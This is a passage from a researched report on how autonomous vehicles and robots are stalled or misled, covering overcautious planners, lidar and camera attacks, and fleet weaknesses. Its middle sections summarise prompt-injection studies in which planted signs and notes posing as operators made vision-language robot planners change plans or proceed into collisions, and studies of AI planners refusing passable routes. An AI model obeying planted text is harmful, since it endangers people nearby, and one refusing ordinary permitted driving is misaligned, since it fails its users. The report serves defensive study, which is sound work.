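Wan and colleagues also suggested detecting suspicious arrangements of objects. Ordinary rubbish can look the same, and an adversary can change the arrangement once detection starts to work. If the vehicle ignores objects it judges to be a trick, a false alarm could cause a crash. Asking a remote assistant to look would be safer, but it takes up a small team's time.

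In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that some over-caution can be removed with less effort. They ran 20,635 tests on Apollo 7.0, each with one other vehicle, and counted collisions, incomplete trips and standing still for too long as failures. They found 520 failures, which they traced to 15 causes. Five of these causes, responsible for 156 failures, resulted only in the vehicle standing still. The researchers patched four of the 15 causes, and those problems disappeared without apparent side effects.

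One of the patched faults arose at stop signs. Apollo stops the vehicle by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, and removes the wall when it is time to go. If the vehicle recalculated its route after its front had crossed the stop line, the planner no longer recognised that the vehicle was at a stop sign, so it never removed the wall. Another patched fault made the planner reject a necessary lane change because the measured distance between two lanes was 8 cm over a limit. Neither fault involved an obstacle that called for caution, which probably explains why the repairs had so few drawbacks.

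The same planner could also drive with too little caution. In two of the failures, it hit a stationary vehicle that it had detected about 20 m ahead, because the software that smooths the ride kept it from braking hard enough. Making the planner less cautious overall would have made those crashes worse without removing the imaginary wall.

### Planners that learn

Wan and colleagues tested programmed rules because, in 2022, they regarded learned planners as experimental. *Decictor* (2024) also tested Apollo, searching for scene changes that made it abandon the best path while that path was still available. Researchers have since found that learned planners can be overcautious too, and these may have no single margin to correct.

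*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tested six learned driving systems and one rule-based system in a simulator. In one set of scenes, two parked cars narrowed the gap ahead step by step. The researchers classified each gap as passable or blocked by its measured width, counting anything above 2.3 m as passable. One learned system, TFv6, stopped at every blocked gap but also refused to drive through passable ones in 8 of 24 runs. The rule-based system was even more cautious and needed a gap of about 3.1 m for a car 1.84 m wide.

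When a vending machine and two waste bins stood at the edge of an open road, TFv6 refused to pass in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing reached into the lane. It passed in every run only when the objects reached furthest in. If it had been keeping a fixed margin, it would have refused more often as the objects reached further in. Bulat and colleagues suggest that TFv6 was reacting to the clutter. The type of object may also matter. With 14 different objects placed equally far into the road, TFv6 refused to pass in four of 42 runs, two with the vending machine and two with a plastic chair, but four refusals are too few to be sure.

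Training that removes this caution can also remove the ability to stop when the way is blocked. Bulat and colleagues also tested a learned navigation system for a warehouse robot. Faced with stacks of cartons, it stopped at all 15 blocked gaps but got through only 11 of 35 passable ones. After the researchers retrained the whole network on examples from other scenes, it got through all 35 passable gaps but drove into the cartons at all 15 blocked ones. A neighbouring aisle was open throughout, but neither version used it.

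Common scores can hide both kinds of error. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined the comfort score of Bench2Drive, a widely used test for learned driving systems. The score measured the share of one-second periods without harsh movement, so time spent standing still counted as comfortable. Across eight systems, comfort and time spent stationary had a correlation of 0.97, and the systems that got stuck most often ranked as the most comfortable. Scoring comfort per metre driven reduced the correlation to 0.06. In the tests by Bulat and colleagues, the main driving score could favour driving through an obstruction. A system that pushed through blocked gaps averaged 52.2, while those that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6.

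Large general-purpose AI models may be better at getting past obstacles. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated test in which a vehicle blocked the lane. Opus 5 reversed after its first attempts failed and then got past. Waiting helped only when the model kept reassessing the scene. GPT-6 Astra waited, corrected its estimate of how the other vehicle was moving, and went round. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, kept misreading the scene until it ran out of time, and had a collision.

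Robots that take spoken instructions can also stop for harmless words. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) gave short, plausible safety warnings to four AI models controlling a simulated household robot. In the worst conditions, the models stopped the robot in up to 98% of trials. The researchers tried giving the models seven sets of instructions, and those that reduced false stops also weakened the response to real hazards. Some merely replaced the stop with false alarms or endless acknowledgements. Models did better when they could check a warning against the camera image. Steinberg and Gal recommend redesigning the system so that unverified speech does not go directly to the model that chooses the robot's actions.

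### What is known about commercial fleets

Wan and colleagues tested open-source planners because they had no access to commercial code. Baidu, which develops Apollo, also runs robotaxis, but that does not show that its taxis had the same flaws then or have them now.

Wan and colleagues' best evidence from a commercial car is a passenger's video of a Waymo car that got stuck near cones that were not blocking its way. Remote staff intervened twice and made matters worse. A roadside team had to come out, and the trip ended more than ten minutes late. The screen in the car showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspected the planner. They could not confirm this because there was no official explanation, and a passenger's screen may leave out information that the planner uses. *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports a longer case, in which a woman was stuck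 behind two Waymo cars at a junction for 50 minutes and eventually called the police. A planning fault, a lost connection or a failed sensor could explain that stop.

Waymo's cars have driven many miles on city streets full of bins, bicycles and boxes, which suggests that such objects rarely stop them for long. Shorter stops could still be common, because remote assistants may resolve them within a minute or two and the companies publish no figures. The mileage is weaker evidence about objects placed deliberately, because an arrangement that almost never occurs by accident could stop every passing car that runs the same software for as long as the objects stayed there.

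## How can sensors be blocked or deceived?

In the tests with boxes and parked bicycles, planners stopped vehicles even though they had a correct description of the scene. A person can also stop or mislead a vehicle by making that description wrong, for example by smearing paint on a camera lens or shining a laser at a lidar. Neither method requires access to the vehicle's software.

A vehicle whose sensors are blocked or deceived may miss a real object, detect one that does not exist, place an object at the wrong distance, or repeatedly lose and regain track of it. The table gives the physical principle for each type of sensor.

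| Sensor | What it measures | How people block it | How people deceive it | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light from the scene | Cover or dazzle the lens | Alter a sign or project an image | Overlapping cameras, a map of known signs |
| Lidar | Return time of laser pulses | Cover it or swamp its receiver with light | Send false pulses or redirect real ones | Unpredictable pulse timing, coded pulses, other sensors |
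| Radar | Return time and frequency shift of radio waves | Drown out the echoes | Imitate an echo | A varying signal, other sensors |
| Satellite positioning | Arrival times of satellite signals | Drown out the signals | Imitate them with false timing | Wheel and motion sensors, a lidar map |

### Covered and dazzled cameras

Paint on a camera lens blocks part of the image until somebody cleans it off. A dazzling light pushes the camera's pixels to their maximum, so they record white regardless of what is in front of the camera. The camera recovers when the light goes away.

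In *REVIVE*, Choudhry and Das (2026) measured how much a covered lens impairs a vehicle's ability to detect objects and whether software can repair the image. They took ordinary driving images and digitally covered 10 to 30% of each with specks, squares or bands. They ran an object detector on 500 pairs of clean and covered images, using its detections in the clean image as the correct answer. Average recall, the share of those objects that the detector still found, fell to 0.588 in the covered images. In total, it missed 949 of 2,295 objects and reported 193 that it had not found in the clean images.

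Several repair methods made this worse.

| Treatment of the covered image | Average recall | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.588 | – |
| Copying the missing pixels from an aligned clean frame | 0.967 | Under 1 ms |
| A neural network trained to fill gaps | 0.667 | 170 ms |
| Two older methods that extend the surrounding pixels | 0.606 and 0.607 | 8 ms |
| An AI image generator (tested on 400 pairs) | 0.339 | 8.6 s |
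| A filter that smooths out specks | 0.214 | Under 1 ms |

Choudhry and Das call the 0.967 an upper bound. The clean frame was the original version of the covered image, so copying from it restored the missing pixels exactly. A real car would have only earlier frames, taken from a slightly different position. Shifting the clean frame by two pixels reduced recall to 0.802, and a 40-pixel shift reduced it to 0.578, slightly worse than no repair. A parked car might have a well-aligned frame from just before somebody covered the lens, but that frame would not show a child who had since stepped in front of the car.

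Inventing the missing pixels is more dangerous. An image generator fills a gap with whatever looks plausible, which is often empty road. In the generated images, the detector found only 603 real objects, missed 1,257 and reported 566 that did not exist, so nearly half of its detections were false. A blank patch marks an area the vehicle cannot see, so the planner can slow down in case someone is there. Invented clear road removes that warning, and an invented car could make the vehicle brake unnecessarily. The generator is also far too slow. It takes 8.6 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 120 m in that time.

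The automatic version of REVIVE used the filter for specks and the generator for larger patches, the two methods with the lowest recall. Without any check on the repairs, its recall was 0.304, about half that of the unrepaired images. Choudhry and Das then added a quality gate, which rejected a repair if it reduced recall, added false detections or differed too much from the clean image. The gate rejected about three-quarters of the repairs and raised recall to 0.608, only 0.02 above that of the unrepaired images. It could hardly have made recall worse than with no repair, because it had the clean image to compare with. A car on the road has no such image, and Choudhry and Das left a gate that doesn't need one for future work.

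Detecting a covered lens looks more useful than repairing the picture. REVIVE's detector distinguished covered images from clean ones with 97% accuracy. If it wrongly flagged 3% of clean frames from a camera taking 30 a second, it would raise about one false alarm a second, so the vehicle should act only when several frames give the same result. The detector may also be less accurate on real vandalism, because wet paint and smeared mud have softer edges than digital patches. Once the vehicle detects a covered camera, it can rely more on its other sensors, slow down or stop.

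### False and missing objects in lidar

If a lidar's laser pulse returns after a time t, and c is the speed of light, the distance to the object is

d = c × t / 2

A lidar pulse takes 200 billionths of a second to travel to an object 30 m away and back. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains that false pulses are hard to recognise because they arrive as light, just as real reflections do. The attacker therefore doesn't need to touch the sensor or alter its digital data.

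In early experiments, researchers recorded a lidar's pulse and sent it back to create a false object. The object always appeared further away than the attacker, because the reply could not leave before the pulse had arrived. To make an object appear closer, an attacker has to predict the lidar's next pulse. Many newer lidars prevent this by varying their pulse timing at random, and some also code their pulses and reject returns without the right code. Both features make attacks harder, although manufacturers introduced them to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other.

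Hiding a real object requires less prediction than faking one, because an attacker can flood the lidar's receiver until it loses the real reflections. Before 2025, researchers had tried lidar attacks on moving vehicles only at speeds up to 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested them at up to 60 km/h in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025). A person drove a car with a lidar along a private road towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while the researchers attacked the lidar from the roadside.

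At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time at distances of 20 to 70 m, and 85% at closer range. The researchers give 20 m as the braking distance from 60 km/h, which leaves out the delay before the brakes act. With the half-second delay used in the earlier stopping example, a car needs about 28 m to stop. If the pedestrian were in the lane and reappeared at 20 m, the car would hit them at nearly 40 km/h.

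Sato and colleagues also adapted the attack to a lidar with coded pulses. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian every time beyond 40 m, but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 m. The detector missed the pedestrian about as often (51%) without an attack at that shorter range, so there is no evidence that the attack worked there. Coded pulses seem to give some protection at short range, although the two lidars also used different detection software.

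The researchers then attacked a small test vehicle driven by Autoware, the open-source system in which PlanFuzz found two planning flaws. At 5 km/h, the vehicle failed to detect an inflatable car and drove into it. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack continued. These tests show that an error in one sensor can determine whether a vehicle brakes, at least if the vehicle detects obstacles with lidar. The researchers did not test a commercial robotaxi, and acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have countermeasures. Before publishing, they informed companies working on automated driving.

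An attacker can deceive a lidar with a mirror instead of a laser. A pulse that bounces off the mirror may hit an object elsewhere and return, which makes that object appear to be behind the mirror. The pulse may also never return, which leaves a gap where the mirror stands. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that simulating this effect on Autoware caused false objects, missing objects and hazardous driving. Coded pulses would not help much, because the lidar receives its own pulses by a misleading route. Electromagnetic interference can also disturb a lidar's internal circuits, as *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes, so checking the incoming light does not protect against every kind of attack.

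Sato and colleagues recommend lidars with stronger randomisation and coding, and software that recognises the scattered points typical of a flooded receiver. They also suggest that the vehicle slow down when this happens. More elaborate coding needs more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

### From a false object to a hazard

A vehicle often has a simple safety controller that can brake regardless of what the main planner has decided. Automatic emergency braking usually relies on the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. At 100 km/h, a controller with a threshold of 1.2 seconds brakes hard when it registers a stationary object 33 m ahead, whether the object is real or a false detection.

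In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated both emergency braking with this threshold and a cruise control that kept a gap of at least 1.8 seconds. They tested how the controllers would react by altering the list of detected objects, without simulating the laser or the mirror.

A false object caused emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs. In nearly three-quarters of those cases, the object lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The vehicle never hit anything because the object wasn't real, but the gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds in 38.7% of the affected runs. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard until they stop, the driver behind must react within the time gap to avoid a crash, so a driver 1.2 seconds behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit the car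 in front.

Missing objects were more dangerous to the vehicle itself. When the car ahead vanished from the list for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of motorway runs ended in a collision. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked an average of 0.6 seconds late. Flickering detections made the vehicle brake and release repeatedly in 52.4% of runs.

Ganiuly and colleagues found that simple changes to the controller helped:

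- Requiring an object to appear in three frames in a row cut false emergency braking by 63.7%.
- Slowing down when detections became unstable reduced motorway collisions from missing objects from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs, and increased travel time by 6.8%.
- Limiting how quickly the braking force could change eliminated the repeated braking in 78.5% of affected runs.

The three-frame rule works like the two sweeps that a warehouse scanner waits for, and it also delays the response to a real obstacle. At ten frames a second, the delay is 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 5.6 m. An adversary who knows the rule can also try to keep the false object visible for longer.

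The exact percentages may be unreliable because the figures for normal driving conflict. Ganiuly and colleagues report that the time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds, yet emergency braking, which should start at 1.2 seconds, occurred in 6.1% of runs. They give a maximum deceleration of 6.0 m/s² but also report that 4.8% of events exceeded 6.5 m/s². The basic mechanism does not depend on these numbers, since any controller that reacts to a single detection will react to a false one.

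### Radar and satellite positioning

Radar sends out radio waves and calculates an object's distance from the time the echo takes to return and its speed from the shift in the echo's frequency. Radio noise on the same frequencies can drown out the echo, and a false echo can make an object appear nearer or further away. Cruise control might then brake unnecessarily or close in on the car ahead. Sato and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment that falsified the distance measured by a radar of the type used in vehicles. Varying the transmitted signal makes echoes harder to imitate, and a camera or lidar can be used to check the radar's readings.

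A satellite positioning receiver calculates its location from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or replace them with false ones. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes successful attacks on commercial civilian receivers and an attack designed to make a vehicle leave its planned route.

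A lost signal is easier to handle than a false one, because the receiver can report the loss and the vehicle can track its own movement for a while using its wheels and motion sensors. These sensors also expose a false position that suddenly jumps. A jump of 20 m in a tenth of a second would mean a speed of 720 km/h. A false position that drifts slowly is harder to notice, and the car in the earlier example had only 0.6 m to spare on each side of its lane.

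Many vehicles find their position by comparing their lidar readings with a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes an attack on this method, but assumes that the vehicle follows a fixed route and does not check its position against satellite or motion-sensor data. A vehicle that compares all three sources is harder to deceive, because the attacker has to produce the same false position in each.

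### Altered and projected road signs

Neural networks that recognise road signs can react strongly to patterns that people barely notice. From the late 2010s, researchers exploited this by adjusting a pattern on a computer until the network misread the sign, then printing it. *Rogue Signs* (2018) showed how to alter harmless signs and logos so that software took them for traffic signs, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial car's system. Other early experiments used a projector to show a car false signs.

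Attacks worked much less often in later tests on more cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 against three published attacks that hide a sign from the software. Because the cars' own software was secret, they prepared each attack on two publicly available recognition models. They tested 30 combinations in total, using stop signs and speed limit signs, and ran each one three times. Only two combinations worked, a rate of 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when attacks prepared on one research model were tried on another. Both successful combinations defeated the same car's stop sign recognition in all three runs.

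Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory for signs is one reason. Three of the four models remembered a sign for at least a minute after the researchers had hidden it, and forgot it only when the car passed the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once. Suppose there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability x, independently of the others. The chances of success are

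hiding a sign: xᵐ

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 50% and m = 5, hiding a stop sign succeeds 3% of the time and faking one succeeds 97% of the time. A false stop sign is therefore a more realistic threat than a hidden one, and it is like other disruptions that make a cautious vehicle stop.

Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks, while the car that was fooled twice did remember them. The cars also travelled at only 5 mph (8 km/h), which gave them about 22 seconds to recognise a sign from 50 m away. At 30 mph they would have had less than four seconds, so hiding a sign might be easier in normal traffic. Three runs are also too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally, since one that succeeds half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three.

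All four cars had a human driver and used the software only to display signs. A robotaxi may also have a map of known signs, which would help it detect missing or new ones. But roadworks use real temporary signs, so it cannot ignore every sign that isn't on its map.

### Written signs that misdirect robots

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text and outputs text, to choose their actions. These models can follow written instructions, including ones that a stranger has placed in front of the camera. The attack relies on the model reading the text correctly and following it, so the attacker doesn't need a pattern that confuses the camera.

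Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed a robot arm's workspace containing fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets. They asked three models to plan how to sort the food, with one of 20 misleading notes on the table. The notes changed the plan as intended in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless greeting never produced these changes. Each model's 1,800 trials with misleading notes were ten repeats of 180 situations, so the results are less precise than the total suggests.

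Notes that resembled ordinary labels always failed, but notes written as if they came from an operator or a safety system succeeded in 57 to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the robot's task was worded. Stating the sorting rule explicitly made both models more vulnerable, perhaps because it gave the note a rule to replace. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its explanation. Much of the difference between models came from how often they followed the notes they mentioned, which was 77% of the time for GPT-4o and 21% for Qwen.

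Covering all text in the image before the model processed it stopped every attack. Telling the model to ignore written instructions reduced the success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o and to almost zero for the other two. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that these defences could also stop a robot from reading a medicine label or a warehouse shelf. No robot moved in the experiment. None of the three models is among the latest, so the success rates may not apply to current models.

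*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether printed signs could mislead AI models given camera images from a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its way. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly gave the command to proceed in 4% of tests. With signs that the researchers had optimised by computer, it did so in 88% and 93% of tests in two arrangements. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% and 42%. In one case, GPT-4o stated that moving forward could cause a collision, but gave the sign as a reason to proceed anyway. The researchers suggested filtering text out of images and training models to resist such signs, but did not test either defence.

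A robot's misreading of a sign can also persist after the sign is gone. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes a household robot that records the objects it recognises in a three-dimensional map. If misleading text makes the robot mislabel an object, the error stays in the map and affects later plans.

A road vehicle cannot solve the problem by ignoring all text, because some signs are useful. In an example from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), an instruction to turn right could direct a vehicle round a roadblock or over a cliff. As with a traffic cone, the vehicle cannot tell who put the sign there. Chang and colleagues tested six existing defences, which all made models ignore too many useful signs. Their own method uses separate AI agents to interpret the scene and judge whether a sign is reliable before another part of the system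 acts on it. It kept more than 95% of the useful signs and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. That might be good enough for a household robot that can ask its owner, but a road vehicle that ignored even one in 20 genuine warnings would be unsafe.

### From the laboratory to commercial vehicles

High success rates in research do not show that the same attacks work on commercial vehicles.

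| Attack | Result in research tests | Result on a commercial system |
|---|---|---|
| Covered lens | Recall of 0.588 with digital patches (Choudhry and Das) | Not tested |
| Hiding an object from lidar | At least 96% at 20 to 70 m and 60 km/h, on a commercial lidar (Sato and colleagues) | Not tested on a robotaxi |
| Hiding a road sign | Average of 51.6% in the original papers | 2 of 30 combinations (Wang and colleagues) |
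| Misleading text | 88% and 93% with GPT-4o on a small robotic car (Burbano and colleagues) | Not tested on a commercial robot |

Only the sign attacks have a direct comparison, and their success rate fell by a factor of nearly eight. Reducing the other figures by the same factor would be wrong, because the sign attacks had to transfer from a known recognition model to unknown software, whereas paint blocks light from any camera. The lidar attacks were already tested on commercial sensors, so the main uncertainty is how the rest of a robotaxi's system would handle the bad data.

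### How far does combining sensors help?

Most of the defences above involve comparing sensors, which engineers call sensor fusion. How well this works depends on what the vehicle does when the sensors disagree. Suppose a vehicle has three sensors, each of which misses a real obstacle 5% of the time and reports a false one 1% of the time, independently of the others. An attacker takes complete control of one. The table shows how often the vehicle makes each mistake under three simple rules for handling disagreements.

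| Rule for braking | Misses a real obstacle: normally | Misses a real obstacle: under attack | Brakes for a false one: normally | Brakes for a false one: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 0.25% | 3.0% | 100% |
| At least two agree | 0.7% | 9.8% | 0.03% | 2.0% |
| All three agree | 14% | 100% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

Braking when any sensor reports an obstacle gives the best protection against hidden objects, but it lets an attacker stop the vehicle by deceiving a single sensor. Requiring two sensors to agree makes that much harder, but the vehicle then misses more real obstacles. Real systems give each sensor a weight, which may depend on the weather, the distance and the type of object, rather than simply counting votes. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, traces how hiding an object from the lidar can lead to a collision. One condition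 is that the lidar dominates when the sensor data are combined. A vehicle with several sensors can therefore still be about as vulnerable as one that relies on lidar alone.

Sato and colleagues consider current sensor fusion "far from being sufficient as a defense", because robotaxis depend heavily on lidar and other sensors have their own weaknesses. They also think an attacker could target several lidars at once. Their warning is fair, but their test vehicle doesn't show how a robotaxi with working cameras and radar would respond. Deceiving different types of sensor in the same way at the same moment is much harder than deceiving a single lidar.

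Fusion helps least when only one type of sensor can provide the necessary information. Lidar and radar can confirm that a sign exists, but they generally cannot read it, and neither can tell whether a traffic light is red. If paint covers the camera that faces the lights, the vehicle needs another camera with the same view. All the sensors can also fail together. Someone who throws a tarpaulin over a robot, as people reportedly did to the K5 in San Francisco, can block both its cameras and its lidar.

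## What can an attack on software, radio links or a whole fleet do?

Someone who paints over a camera or shines a laser at a lidar has to be near the vehicle, and usually affects only one. But the vehicles in a fleet run the same software, get instructions from the same servers and rely on the same support team when they get stuck. An intruder who compromised any of these could stop or misdirect hundreds of vehicles at once.

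The last column of the table separates what has happened from what researchers have only shown to be possible.

| Route | Normal purpose | What an attacker could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network inside the vehicle | Carries commands to the steering and brakes | Send false commands | Researchers did this to a human-driven car |
| Over-the-air updates | Deliver new software to the fleet | Install harmful software on every vehicle | Researchers altered software files on a model car |
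| Radio messages from traffic signals | Give the colour of a light and the time until it changes | Block the messages | Researchers blocked similar messages to real equipment and simulated the effect on traffic |
| Robot control apps and servers | Give robots their tasks | Take over other people's robots | Researchers found flaws that allowed this |
| Remote assistance | Advises vehicles that are unsure how to proceed | Cause more requests than staff can answer | A power cut did this by accident |
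| Booking and dispatch | Sends vehicles to customers | Send many vehicles to one place | Pranksters did this in San Francisco |

### Software inside the vehicle

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that exchange messages over an internal network. Older designs accepted every message, so an intruder who got into a minor computer, such as the entertainment system, might be able to send commands to the brakes. In 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep over the mobile network while a journalist was driving it, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the flaw. Newer designs filter messages between the entertainment system and the controls. An AV needs this protection even more, because nobody on board is ready to take over.

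Over-the-air updates let a manufacturer repair such flaws without a recall, but they could also carry harmful code to every vehicle. The manufacturer therefore attaches a digital signature, which proves that the file came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has changed it since. The signature does not protect against code that an intruder inserts before the manufacturer signs the update. Sending each update to a few vehicles first limits the damage if the problem shows up quickly.

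*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) lists weak points and defences for each layer of a driving system. It recommends keeping verified backups of critical parts, using different kinds of sensors and software for the same job, and changing the configuration from time to time so that an intruder cannot rely on it. Variety is especially useful in a fleet because identical cars share every flaw. A backup that is a copy of the same program also shares its flaws. However, each extra program must also be developed and tested.

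They tested the backup on a small model car by altering the files its software used to recognise objects. The car's computer regularly calculated a hash, a short code that changes if anything in a file changes, and compared it with a stored value. When the two differed, the computer switched to a backup program and restored the original files while the car kept moving. It detected every alteration. In one run, it took 0.03 seconds to detect the change and another 0.002 seconds to restore the files.

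Detection would often take longer than that. The computer checked the files every one, three or five seconds, so an alteration at a random moment would go unnoticed for half the interval on average. With five-second checks that is 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 35 m. A hash check also detects only differences from the trusted version, so it would miss harmful code in the manufacturer's own update.

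### Flaws in commercial robots

In September 2025 two security researchers published a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including four-legged and humanoid models. Someone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, and malicious software could then spread from it to other Unitree robots nearby. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates.

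A month earlier, another researcher had reported that the servers of Pudu Robotics, which makes serving and delivery robots, did not properly check whether people sending commands to a robot were authorized to control it. An outsider could have cancelled deliveries or redirected businesses' robots. Pudu fixed the flaw after the researcher contacted some of its customers.

In 2022 the security company Cynerio found flaws in the server that controls Aethon's TUG robots, AGVs that carry medicines and linen around hospitals. The flaws could have let an intruder direct a hospital's whole fleet. Aethon issued updates to fix them.

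All three reports described what an intruder could do, not attacks that had taken place. The server flaws could be exploited from farther away, whereas the Unitree attacker had to start near a robot. In each case, an independent safety scanner would limit the harm if it could stop the robot whatever route the server had ordered. An intruder could still misdirect the robot but would find it much harder to make it hit someone. This protection works only if the intruder can't also change the scanner's settings.

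### Flooding the messages from traffic signals

Some vehicles receive radio messages from traffic signals. These help because a camera can show the colour of a light but not how long that colour will last, and a lorry can block the camera's view. *Human Driver Temperament* (Bello, Comert and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who sends so many junk messages that vehicles have no capacity left to process the real ones.

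The researchers linked a simulator that worked out which messages arrived to another that moved vehicles along a model of a street in South Carolina. They varied the share of automated vehicles (six levels from 10 to 90%), how the human drivers drove (four levels from cautious to aggressive), the fallback that the automated vehicles used when messages stopped, and whether there was an attack. They planned ten runs of each combination, or 960 in total, and 954 finished. They then compared each run that had an attack with an otherwise identical run without one.

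A vehicle began switching to its fallback after half a second without a valid message, and the handover took one second. Under the stopping fallback, the vehicle braked gently and waited before the stop line until messages returned. Under the other fallback, it kept driving on its own sensors, which in this model could not detect that the light was red.

| Effect of the attack | Stopping fallback | Keep-driving fallback |
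|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles running a red light | +12% (not significant) | +68% |
| Near misses between crossing vehicles | −22% | −3% (not significant) |
| Share of critical rear-end near misses | −2.7 percentage points | −3.1 percentage points |
| Hard braking | +18% (borderline) | +16% (not significant) |

The stopping fallback prevented most of the extra red-light running. Bello and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to vehicles that were too close to the line to make a controlled stop. But the fallback lets an attacker hold up every vehicle that depends on the messages for as long as the flood lasts. The published results do not include this delay, which would be the fallback's main drawback.

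The fall in near misses does not mean that the attack made the junction safer. Bello and colleagues explain that vehicles driving through red lights no longer queued, so there were fewer chances of a rear-end collision. That explanation fits the fallback in which vehicles keep driving, but it is less convincing for the one in which they stop, because that fallback held vehicles before the line.

Even without an attacker, many messages were lost because the vehicles competed for the same radio channel. The share that got through fell from 61% when a tenth of vehicles were automated to 26% when nine-tenths were. The attack reduced it further, to about 18%. The signals sent ten messages a second, so a half-second gap means losing five in a row. If each message arrives or fails independently, the chance of losing any given five is 0.9% at the lowest share of automated vehicles, 22% at the highest,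 and 37% at the highest with an attack. Crowding therefore caused more message loss than the attack did, and reducing it would also help when there is no attack.

The human drivers' temperament also mattered more than the attack for some risks. Critical rear-end near misses were 18 times as common among aggressive drivers as among cautious ones, and hard braking was 13 times as common. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers defined the drivers. Aggressive drivers followed the vehicle in front by an average of 0.8 seconds, compared with two seconds for cautious drivers. All the drivers in a run also had the same temperament, whereas real traffic is mixed, so the difference between two real streets would probably be smaller.

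Drivers' temperament made no detectable difference to how much the attack increased red-light running. Under the keep-driving fallback, however, the attack added about eight hard-braking episodes per 1,000 vehicle-seconds among aggressive drivers and almost none among cautious ones, so a test with only cautious drivers would have missed the increase.

The danger on real roads depends on whether a vehicle needs the messages. Bello and colleagues modelled vehicles that relied on them to decide whether to stop, but a car that reads the lights with its cameras would lose only the countdown. The radio part of the attack is better established. Bello and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which flooding a commercial receiver cut message delivery by 87% and stopped all its collision warnings.

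### How a power cut overloaded remote assistance

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can go, and wait for the answer. Signals began to fail around noon, and the cars managed well for several hours. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

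According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as an early precaution and had not yet adapted them to a larger fleet. Such requests are sensible for one car at one broken signal, but when hundreds of cars send them at once, the cars have to wait their turn.

A short calculation shows how quickly the wait can grow. Suppose K cars each drive for Z minutes between requests, and the assistants can together answer X requests a minute. If an answer takes R minutes to arrive, each car makes one request every Z + R minutes, and all the cars together make K/(Z + R) requests a minute. When every assistant is busy, that rate equals X, so

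R = K/X − Z

For example, if 800 cars each drive for five minutes between requests, and 35 free assistants need 30 seconds per answer, the assistants can answer 70 requests a minute. Each car then waits about 6.4 minutes per request and spends more than half its time standing still. Doubling the number of assistants would cut the wait to about a minute. If the cars asked half as often, the wait would fall to about a minute and a half with no extra staff.

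Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. 829 Waymo cars drove there, so they averaged nearly two long stops each. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops. Some stops were ordinary waits in traffic, and Waymo gave no figure for a normal day. In over 96% of cases the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, about 64.

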